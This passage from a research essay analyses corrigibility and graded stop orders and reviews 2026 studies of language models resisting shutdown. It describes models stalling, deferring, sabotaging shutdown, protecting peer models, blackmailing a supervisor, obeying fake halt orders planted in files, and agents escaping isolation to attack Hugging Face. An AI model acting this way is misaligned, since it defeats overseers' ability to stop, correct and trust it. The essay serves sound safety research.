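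This is a real gain, because an agent that disables the mechanism also prevents every later stop. But stalling is the agent's best choice in every row, so the gain appears only once the overseer has blocked the easier ways to resist, for instance by setting a deadline for stopping and checking the agent's claims independently. The agent then obeys an order to pause or slow down, though it still disables the mechanism if ordered to shut down.

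Resistance that takes little effort, such as stalling or misleading people, can also do a lot of harm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that an AI system that seeks power but doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed. This argument assumes that the system stops promptly and doesn't hide what it is doing, so it doesn't apply to a system that stalls or misleads people.

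The value of 6 for a pause holds only if the agent will resume. People often pause a system to investigate it, and shut it down if they find a fault. If r is the chance that a pause ends in shutdown, obeying is worth 6 × (1 − r). When r is above one in six, this is less than 5, and the agent again does better by disabling the mechanism. An agent with a fault to hide may therefore have as much reason to resist a pause as a shutdown.

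Repeated pauses have a similar effect. If each pause subtracts 4, two pauses leave the agent with 2. Disabling the mechanism subtracts 5, but only once, so the agent is left with 5.

### A separate correction for each stop

Utility indifference compensates an agent for whatever it would lose from a stop. Designers need only one correction for a single button, but in the worked case they need one for each type of stop: 3 for a slowdown, 4 for a pause and 10 for shutdown.

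Suppose the correction for a pause is 5 when it should be 4. A pause is now worth 11, so the agent will give up anything worth less than 1 to cause one, perhaps by raising a false alarm. It also has a reason to turn an order to slow down into a pause, even though the correction for slowing down is accurate. If the correction for a pause is too low by more than 1, the agent stalls.

Designers wouldn't have to set these numbers by hand. The formula that Soares and colleagues studied calculates the correction from the agent's own expectations, and designers could extend it to each kind of stop k:

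f_k = E[U_N | no stop] − E[U_k | stop k]

They would still have to write U_k, which describes what counts as slowing down or pausing properly. The estimates would also have to stay accurate throughout the work, because a pause just before a deadline can reduce the agent's utility far more than the same pause a day earlier. There could be an error of 1 if the agent changed its plan but the correction was still based on the old one.

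Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes the exact balance between a short run and a long one as "a knife edge" that designers will rarely achieve. With three kinds of stop, they have to balance four outcomes, counting the uninterrupted run. POST is meant to avoid the need for this precision, because the agent still has no preference between runs of different lengths when one of them gets better or worse.

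### Whether POST covers a slowdown

A trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent that works slowly until six o'clock can run for as long as one that works at full speed until six, so POST does not remove the agent's preference for 10 over 7.

Neutrality makes the problem worse, because the condition that stops the agent from accepting a loss to postpone shutdown also requires it to resist the slowdown. Under Thornley's definition, if two options give some probability to the same run lengths, and one is better at some length and no worse at any other, a neutral agent always chooses the better one. Suppose shutdown will come at either five or six o'clock. If the agent stalls, it avoids the slowdown and gets more done by either time, so it must stall.

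Thornley doesn't claim that POST covers such cases. He notes that corrigibility also requires an agent to submit to modification, but he confines his proposal to shutdown. A change of task raises the same problem, since an agent can run as long on its new task as on its old one.

Whether POST covers a pause depends on how designers count timesteps and when the run ends. For example, a four-hour pause might interrupt a ten-hour job. If a timestep is an hour on the clock and the machine goes back to its owner after ten hours, the run has ten steps with or without the pause, and the agent prefers the run without it. If a timestep is an hour of work and the machine still goes back after ten hours on the clock, the pause cuts the run from ten steps to six, so under POST the agent has no preference between the two runs. If the owner instead allows ten hours of work however long they take, both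 runs have ten steps again, and the agent has a reason to avoid the delay.

Thornley mentions that similar conditions might help wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but none between them. Designers could try to extend the idea to milder stops by treating each pattern of stops as a context. The agent would prefer to get more done among runs with an hour's slowdown, but it would have no preference between a slowed run and one at full speed, so it would have no reason to give up even 1 unit to avoid the slowdown.

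However, such an agent might also fail to repair a fault that was slowing it down. To prevent this, designers would have to distinguish slowdowns that an overseer ordered from other slowdowns. That would remove some of the simplicity that makes POST attractive, because the length of a run is easier to check than the reason for a slowdown.

In the worked case, Neutrality rules out most resistance to shutdown itself that would take only a small sacrifice, since a neutral agent won't give up even 1 merely to run longer. One of the two exceptions Thornley discusses is an agent that builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. His remedy is to provide several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. This is a good argument for having more than one stop, but the extra stops needn't be milder.

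The other exception is an agent that treats surviving a stop as evidence of its own power. It may expect to achieve more in a long run if it has resisted than if it has obeyed, and Neutrality then doesn't determine which it chooses. Thornley argues that such an agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, the attempt raises its chance of a longer run from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. This is reassuring only if small efforts have little effect, but in the worked case stalling takes little effort and always succeeds.

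### What a robot learns from a graded order

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants, as in the off-switch game, might learn more from an owner who has more than two answers. As another illustration, suppose the robot is considering an action that may be harmless, safe only if done slowly, or harmful at any speed:

| Type of action | Probability | Value at full speed | Value if slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
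| Harmless | 50% | 10 | 7 |
| Safe only if slow | 30% | −5 | 4 |
| Harmful at any speed | 20% | −20 | −14 |

Switching off is worth 0. If the robot doesn't ask, it does best by going slowly, which is worth 3.5 + 1.2 − 2.8 = 1.9. Asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 if the owner always chooses correctly but can only allow the action or switch the robot off, and 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 if the owner can also say "slow down". The extra answer raises the advantage of asking from 3.1 to 4.3, which gives the robot more reason to leave the switch alone. With that answer available, the robot can also learn whether speed was the only problem.

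This works only if the owner uses the middle answer carefully. An owner who says "slow down" in all three cases, to avoid deciding, tells the robot nothing, so asking is worth 1.9, the same as not asking. Orders to pause have a similar weakness, because they may mean that the action is harmful or only that the overseer wants time to look. Once the robot expects to learn nothing more from its owner, it has no more reason to wait for a graded order than for a press of the switch.

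### Thorstad on what an agent prefers once asked

In the worked case, an order affects what will happen to the agent but not what it prefers. Thorstad thinks the formal arguments for shutdown resistance go wrong by leaving out an order's effect on the agent's preferences.

He applies his looser version of the shutdown problem to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This narrows the question considerably, because an agent that finishes its sums after someone tells it to stop might still heed a warning of disaster.

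Replacing the button with a request also matters, because a request can include reasons and convey urgency, and people can ask for a slowdown as easily as a shutdown.

Thorstad illustrates his argument with his dog, which puts something foul in its mouth and drops it when he asks. Left to itself, the dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once asked, it prefers to drop it. Thorstad calls the first preference unconditional and the second conditional. Under Thornley's First Theorem, an agent tries to prevent or cause a button press unless it has no preference between the results. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to stop.

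He therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may request a shutdown. This can change the agent's choice in two ways.

The agent may change its beliefs, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, minus 1,000 times the chance of a disaster. An agent that puts the chance at 0.1 percent values carrying on at 9. If an emphatic request raises its estimate to 5 percent, carrying on is worth −40 and the agent prefers to stop. It prefers this because it now expects a worse outcome from carrying on, so it need not value obedience for its own sake.

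The request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences may distinguish obeying a request from overriding it, even if everything that follows is the same. This is why Thorstad rejects Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to attempted button manipulation.

His argument gives milder stops a larger role than the worked case did. Let w be how much the agent loses by overriding a request, so that stalling is worth 9 − w. The agent accepts a slowdown if w is above 2, a pause if w is above 3, and shutdown only if w is above 9. An agent with a w of 4 therefore accepts both milder stops but resists shutdown. Designers would still benefit somewhat from giving an agent only a modest regard for people's wishes, but its good behaviour during pauses would be weak evidence that it would accept a shutdown.

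### Counting the goals that fit the training

Thorstad also criticises a theorem which suggests that agents will probably avoid shutdown in situations unlike their training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the fact that many different goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted what the agent had learned to do. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

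Krakovna and Kramar place a trained agent in a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. It can visit the shutdown state only once but some other states repeatedly.

Suppose the agent can either shut down or keep returning to a room. Later rewards are discounted, so all the visits together are worth three times as much as one visit. Under one goal, shutdown scores 4 and each visit scores 1, so the agent shuts down because 4 is more than the visits' total of 3. If the two scores are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the visits total 12, so the agent keeps returning to the room. Both goals fit the training equally well, since neither shutdown nor the room appeared in it.

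If there are n states like the room, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals (90 percent if n is 9) therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects this assumption. In his example, someone who comes across an unattended albino snake should walk away. Listing other options, such as stealing the snake, killing it or using it to frighten children, does not make this conclusion much less likely. The person may never have seen an albino snake, but they have learned about theft. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems generalise in much the same way, and that an agent could work out from similar situations that it should honour a shutdown request.

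This criticism is convincing against the figure n/(n + 1), which weights every goal equally, however strange. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal, and the complete break between training and the new situation, among the simplifying assumptions they hope later work will relax. But the criticism doesn't establish what agents learn about stopping. The agent in CoinRun also generalised from its training, and it learned the wrong lesson. Thorstad accepts that current training may give agents too little experience of shutdown requests, though he says the theorem does nothing to show this.

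The theorem also depends on shutdown being permanent. A paused agent can still reach everything it could reach before, only later. If each step of delay lowers the value of what follows by 1 percent, a pause of ten steps lowers it by about 10 percent. Withdrawing a permission has a larger effect. Suppose the agent could settle in any of nine equally accessible states and loses access to four of them. For about four in nine possible goals, the state it most prefers will be one of those four. By this way of counting, milder stops either reduce the number of goals that give the agent a reason to resist or weaken that reason, but they do not remove it.

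### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Thorstad's argument from conditional preferences works for agents that already give weight to what people want, or whose own goals would suffer in the disaster. The dispute is over whether capable agents will be like this.

An agent that cares only about its task treats a request to stop only as evidence that a stop is likely. Suppose the agent in the worked case can resist only by disabling the mechanism, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of shutdown. Its expected loss from shutdown is 1, and disabling the mechanism would lose it 5, so it leaves the mechanism alone. If a request raises the chance to 90 percent, the expected loss rises to 9 and the agent disables the mechanism, whereas the same request would make Thorstad's dog drop its find.

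Thorstad acknowledges that his reply would fail for agents with little concern for human preferences, but says defenders have to state and support the assumption that agents will be like that. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. It is fair to demand this support from anyone who claims that catastrophic resistance is likely. The demand has less force against a designer who wants a safeguard in case training goes wrong, because that designer cannot assume that the agent has learned to care what people want.

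An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would order the same agents, partway through the same tasks, to slow down, pause, change task or shut down, and would let the agents check that each order was genuine. They would vary how much each order set back the task and how hard it was to resist. If agents weigh the setback against the difficulty of resisting, as in the worked case, they should resist more when they have more to lose, and they should still stall when told to pause if stalling takes little effort. If Thorstad is right, agents should almost never resist any of these orders once the request and the reasons for it are clear. The experiment would be most informative with agents that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue a wrong goal, since those are the agents for which people want a stop button.

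In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a test by inserting shutdown requests into recorded work sessions. Seven language models could stop, defer, refuse or check the request's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the set of tasks. In sessions recorded with software developers, 61 percent of these failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common stated reason there was that the task came first. The high rate of compliance supports Thorstad's view. The remaining failures look more like the trade-off in the worked case, although a model's stated reason doesn't establish why it carried on.

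In all three sets of tasks, the models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. This fits the worked case, in which an agent with nothing to gain from finishing has no reason to resist. But in the developers' sessions, a plain order to halt from a human overseer worked almost as well, with 0.4 percent non-compliance compared with 0.3, so the comparison is only suggestive. All six requests that Biyani and colleagues used were to end the work, not to pause or slow it, so their results cannot show whether models would defer less often if they had less to lose.

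## How language models respond when told to stop

Researchers who test whether language models resist shutdown have reported resistance rates from 0 to 95 percent. The rate depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and what the researchers count as resistance. In many of the studies, researchers score each run as a yes or a no, so the results cannot show whether a model asked for time, or objected and then stopped.

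### An unfinished list of maths problems

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports one of the best-known experiments. Thirteen leading models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. According to Thorstad, a model was counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

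The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers also told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

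This scoring method has only two values, so a model would count as complying if it objected and then let the script run, or if it tried to stay on and failed. The models also faced only a full shutdown, so the results do not show whether Grok 4 would have accepted a pause.

### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish

In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They concluded from the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro produced as it worked that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

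Thorstad also reports that, in this follow-up, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers told them they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace it. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after hearing this.

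Some readers thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter proposed that the models can recognize that staying on is useful for many goals, but do not treat this as enough reason to override an explicit instruction. Another distinguished two forms of instrumental convergence: a narrow one, in which shutdown would prevent a model from finishing its current task, and a general one, in which training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. This commenter saw little evidence of the general form in the experiment.

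The original team agrees with Nanda that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and it did not claim to have found a will to survive. The stop-button scenario requires only a drive of this kind, since Miles's robot resists shutdown only so that it can make the tea. However, nobody can add a condition to the robot's goal once it is running, whereas one more sentence in the prompt changed what most of these models did.

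Clear instructions have not always stopped models from resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, reports that some models still blackmailed people when the prompt contained explicit safety warnings. But nobody in this scenario had told the model to stop. Trying to prevent an expected order is a different failure from disobeying one already given, and an instruction about how to treat shutdown orders may not cover it.

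### Thorstad's reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He doubts that the experiments support the further claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. His four reasons all concern the maths experiment, which he regards as the most comprehensive study so far.

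Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had finished their sums, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after learning that its work is dangerous. This objection is valid but limited, and it applies to almost every study in this field. It also means that a good result proves less, since a model that stops work on an unimportant task might not stop work on an important one.

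The experiment was also a single study of a single task. This objection is weaker now that researchers have tried other tasks, but their results partly support it, because the rates vary greatly between tasks.

Thorstad's third reason is that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. His argument is fair for the runs in which the researchers asked the models to allow shutdown. In the runs without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

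His last reason is Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that further clarification removed the resistance. This finding is useful in practice because people who build a stop mechanism can write its message in advance and test it. But they would need to test it on each new model, because the instruction that Grok 4 did not follow 67 percent of the time already specified what to do if shutdown conflicted with the task.

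### Interrupting ordinary work

The shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues inserted into recorded work sessions covered many more situations. Each model had to respond as if the work so far were its own. The recordings came from three collections, with 50 tasks or sessions from each:

- SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software.
- Terminal-Bench 2, in which they do jobs by typing commands into a computer.
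- SWE-chat, which contains developers' own sessions with coding agents.

With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, this made 63,000 planned tests.

The team's overall rates of non-compliance, between 0.8 and 3.6 percent, combine three kinds of response: asking for a delay, refusing and carrying on with the task. They do not include replies that contained no recognisable decision, such as empty ones. The team's more detailed figures make it possible to separate these outcomes. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

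| Response | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 968 | 903 | 967 |
| Gave no decision | 24 | 60 | 19 |
| Asked for a delay | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Refused | under 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Carried on | 7 | 26 | 4 |

On Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate was 3.6 percent, but nearly 10 percent of requests did not produce a stop because some decisions were missing. It is hard to say how much the missing decisions matter. Some may come from models that tried to stop but got the format wrong, and an agent that sends an empty reply is at least not doing more work.

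How models failed also depended on the setting. On the two benchmarks, most failing models carried on, so an overseer who watched only for refusals and requests for delay would have missed them. In the developers' sessions, the most common failure was asking for a delay. Among models that failed there after confirming that the order was genuine, 81 percent asked for a delay, 11 percent refused and 9 percent carried on.

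Some of those deferrals were harmless. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for more time, but still chose the option labelled "defer". Such cases made up almost half of the failures on the plainest request, which began "Stop now, please". Nearly all the failures on that request came from Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model. It failed to comply 18 percent of the time, the highest rate for any pairing of model and request in those sessions, but confusion about the label may have caused many of these failures. On Terminal-Bench, a command that only told the computer to wait could count as continuing to work.

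Other delays had a purpose. Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then deferred it because it had not yet submitted its finished repair. Many employers would want a worker to save a finished repair before going home, but someone stopping a dangerous system would not want to wait. Biyani and colleagues had ordered the models to stop immediately, so they were right to count this as a failure. It is still a much smaller failure than ignoring the order, but their overall rate counts both equally.

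The tests would also score a model as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever asking for a shutdown, and a finer scale would not fix this. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the stop mechanism inside the agent's working environment to see whether the agent interferes with it. They also want to test models that researchers have deliberately given a wrong goal, because the only goal at stake in their experiments was the one in the prompt.

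### Checking who gave the order

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, in which the request arrived as plain text with no identified sender. In a third set, again without the check, they hid a fake order in a file or database result that the agent read during its work. The order was presented as a human overseer's request for an emergency halt. An agent should not obey such text, because anyone able to edit the file or database could have put it there.

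The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the last shows how many of the 32 fake orders stopped the model.

| Model | Stopped, with check | Non-compliant, with check | No decision, with check | Stopped, without check | Stopped by fake order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 93.3 | 5 |
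| Kimi K3 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 70.9 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 96.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 92.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 77.0 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at obeying real orders to stop, but it also stopped for more than three quarters of the fake ones. Qwen ignored all the fake orders but was the worst at obeying real ones. A developer who looked only at how often models obey real orders would therefore prefer models that strangers can switch off. There were too few fake orders to separate models with similar scores, such as Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6-Sol, but the gap between Gemini and Qwen is far too large to be chance.

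Biyani and colleagues report that non-compliance was usually much higher without the signature check. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because they counted replies with no decision as non-compliant only in the tests without the check. For example, Fable 5's non-compliance on SWE-bench appears to fall from 3.7 to 0.1 percent with the check, but the model stopped almost as often without the check (96.3 percent of cases) as with it (97.1 percent).

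The share of requests that led to a stop is a fairer measure. By this measure, the check helped six of the seven models on Terminal-Bench, with large gains for Kimi K3, Qwen and Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped much less often with the check, mainly because more of its replies contained no decision. Adding a check adds a step that an agent can get wrong when someone wants it to stop.

Even when the models could verify a request's signature, they often didn't. On Terminal-Bench, they obtained a confirmed signature in 47 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 7 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol to 84 percent for Grok 4.6. In 39 percent of the failures to comply, the model said the request looked suspicious. Most of these failures came from Qwen, and few followed an attempt to verify the request. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 percent of cases after a confirmed signature and in 28.7 percent of cases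 without one. This does not prove that checking made Qwen more obedient, since it may have been more likely to check requests it was already inclined to accept.

### What the message says and when it comes

In Miles's story the owner presses a button, but people usually stop a language model with words, which can be read in more than one way. Biyani and colleagues found that, without the signature check, the least effective request was a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its budget. Although the warning also told models to terminate immediately, they failed to comply in 21 percent of cases on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench. They failed to comply with an emergency halt from a human overseer in only 1 percent and 3 percent of cases, respectively.

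Some models took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In the main tests, Kimi K3 responded to it by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This looks more like a misreading of the order to stop than a decision to defy it, but the agent keeps working in both cases.

The timing of a request also affected compliance, but the direction varied. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end, where models more often said that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 22 to 3 percent over the same span, mostly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious. In the developers' sessions, timing made little difference to the overall rate. A test that always interrupted agents at the halfway point would have missed both changes.

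In a further test on SWE-bench, the team gave 19 models one direct order to stop, again without a signature check. Fifteen failed to comply in 10 percent of cases or fewer, and seven, including Anthropic's Opus 5, never failed. The highest failure rates were 78 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B and 44 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The three most capable models had resisted the most in the maths experiment, but this test does not show that pattern, since its highest failure rate came from a very small model.

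Each of these figures comes from 50 replies, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 8 percent of cases here and in 18 percent when the team gave it the same order in another set of runs. Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench, which would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 0.1 percent. But those tests reused the same 50 tasks and six requests, so the rate on other tasks could be higher. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

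### Counting more than yes and no

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a very small model imagined scenarios and let it answer each one only with KEEP, which left a process running, or STOP. Davaripour aimed to detect shutdown scenarios and push the model towards STOP by adjusting its internal activity, without changing its answers to other questions.

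The method changed the answer in only two of 96 new shutdown scenarios, and in both it worked with the options in one order but not the other. A preference that depends on which option comes first is weak evidence of any attitude to shutdown. Davaripour also notes that the model was only choosing the next word, and that no process stopped or resisted. If the model had been given a third option, such as asking who had ordered the shutdown, some of its KEEP answers might have turned out to reflect uncertainty.

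*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a more informative design. An agent performs a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and similar properties, then writes a summary. After its first or second command, it receives an order to halt. The researchers record whether it stops at once, whether its final message mentions the halt, and how many more commands it runs. They also run the task without a halt to confirm that the agent otherwise finishes.

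These measures can distinguish agents that a yes-or-no score would treat as equal. Suppose one agent runs one more command and then reports that it has halted on request, while another runs six more and submits its summary without mentioning the request. Neither stopped immediately. An overseer could allow for the first agent's short delay, but the second agent also hid the attempt to stop it.

### Pauses and changes of plan

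In shutdown experiments, researchers almost always order the agent to stop working permanently. Most researchers who study milder interruptions want to make agents more useful, so they measure how well an agent handles an interruption rather than whether it resists.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) covers agents that carry out long tasks on websites when the user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement partway through. The researchers compared interrupted and uninterrupted runs of the same tasks, measuring final success and the extra effort needed to recover. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already done on the site with what the user now wanted.

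An agent that keeps filling a shopping basket after its user withdraws the request may be resisting, or it may have lost track of the change. Removing its incentive to resist would not help in the second case. A test that records only whether the agent continued would not distinguish between the two.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested whether five voice agents would resume reporting results after a user interrupted them, as their instructions required. On average, they resumed 74 percent of the time after a pause but only 49 percent of the time after a question from the user. One agent, Realtime 2, resumed in 5 percent of cases after a pause and never after a question. The agents also had trouble working out how much the user had already heard.

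If a paused agent often fails to resume, or resumes but leaves things out, a pause can lose nearly as much work as a shutdown. Overseers would then hesitate to pause the agent for the same reasons they hesitate to shut it down.

### When agents protect one another

A study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tested whether agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Golem.de, agents interfered with a partner's shutdown in 38.3 percent of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), which names Thilo Hagendorff as the team's leader, instead reports that 38 percent of agents sabotaged their own shutdown.

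The researchers gave the agents no task to finish before the shutdown and asked them only to explore their surroundings. The drive to complete a task accounts for much of the resistance in the maths experiment, but it cannot easily explain this result. The interference almost disappeared when the agents had a task unrelated to the shutdown, and rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

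An unfinished task thus seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments. It gives an agent a reason to resist when shutdown threatens that task, but may keep the agent busy with something else when shutdown threatens only a partner. If so, the 38.3 percent figure applies to idle agents that come across a shutdown mechanism, and busy agents in ordinary use might interfere much less.

The team also varied how final the shutdown seemed. Agents interfered more when it appeared permanent, and much less when their surroundings made it look routine. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether agents resist milder stops less, and it favours the critics of the stop-button scenario. It is still indirect, because the agents that interfered were not the ones facing shutdown, and a routine shutdown is not the same as a pause or a slowdown.

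Interference was also more common in larger groups and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it. These results matter most to anyone planning to have AI agents supervise and stop other agents, since an agent in that role has to carry out the order itself.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, reached a similar conclusion with different models. Every model it evaluated acted to protect itself or another model, though nobody had given it that goal. The behaviour included making deliberate errors in their answers, interfering with shutdown and pretending to be aligned with what people wanted. The models may have differed in how often and how openly they did this.

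Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that used scheming, deception, data theft and sabotage to keep other models from being turned off. Openness matters because an overseer who sees an open refusal knows the stop has failed and can try another method, while a covert refusal leaves the overseer believing the other model is off. A score that records only whether the other model stayed on would be the same in both cases.

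### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. To estimate how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts from the two benchmarks averaged more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, even before the shutdown request. The developers' sessions averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 when the request and the model's response were included.

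The judges suspected that nearly everything was a test. Transcripts of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so by this measure the developers' sessions looked no more like tests than real work does. But the rise from 0.43 to 0.79 suggests that the shutdown exchange itself signals a test. If stop orders are common in tests and rare in ordinary work, an agent that receives one has good reason to suspect a test.

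It is less clear how this affects the results. Terminal-Bench looked the most like a test and had the most non-compliance, although one might expect a model that suspects a test to behave well, which would make the measured rates of non-compliance too low. The three collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how suspicion affects behaviour, and the judges' suspicions are only a proxy for what the tested models recognised.

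Replaying a recording also differs from stopping a live agent. The team blocked every command that a model tried to run after the request, and a model that chose to stop had only written that it was stopping. The test used made-up stop orders in recordings of developers' real sessions. The team selected sessions that it could replay and left out very short and very long ones.

No company appears to have published how often its agents fail to stop in real use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 caused damage, but a single incident does not give a rate. Calculating one would require counting the genuine stop orders people gave, including the successful ones that nobody had reason to report. It would also require a record of what each agent did next, since a two-second delay to save a file and an hour of further work would otherwise both count as failures to stop.

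## How AI systems are stopped in practice and in law

Three cases from the summer of 2026 support the critics' claim that people stop real AI systems by degrees. In two of them, however, how much people stopped the system depended more on the controls they had than on what they wanted.

### A partial order and a full withdrawal

In June, after the US government's order about foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users. It had already partly restricted both models. According to Perez, they were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers, programs that sort incoming requests and that passed any touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could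 use it.

The Commerce Department issued the order three days after the model's public release, and it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. It was an export-control directive, a measure designed to control foreign access rather than halt a running system. The order stopped people from using the model but left it intact, so Anthropic could restore access.

The eventual fix was a classifier that blocked one method of bypassing the safeguards, a much narrower measure than the withdrawal. The government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Perez points out that existing provisions on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of staged return, in which each step depends on evidence.

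An operator can stop part of a service only if its software can already separate that part from the rest. Anthropic could separate requests by subject but not users by nationality. If it could also have separated users by nationality, American users would have stayed connected under the same order.

### A halt by the victim

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. It had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

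Hugging Face's security team and agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. They didn't need anyone's permission, and signs of a break-in were enough evidence to act. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

Hugging Face had the evidence of the attack but could defend only its own systems. It did not control the agents' servers or the model behind them, so it could not have stopped them from attacking someone else. OpenAI could have stopped the agents directly, but it did not yet know they were responsible for the attack.

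It would also have been hard to know what a single switch should turn off. The first public account described one system straying in pursuit of a test objective, so anyone acting on it would have looked for one agent to shut down. The investigations that OpenAI and two outside groups published in August were the first to establish that hundreds of agents had taken part.

Hugging Face stopped the agents by ending their access, without giving them an order they could obey or resist. Perez recommends this kind of stop, but Hugging Face used it after the agents had broken in.

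### Pausing part of a project

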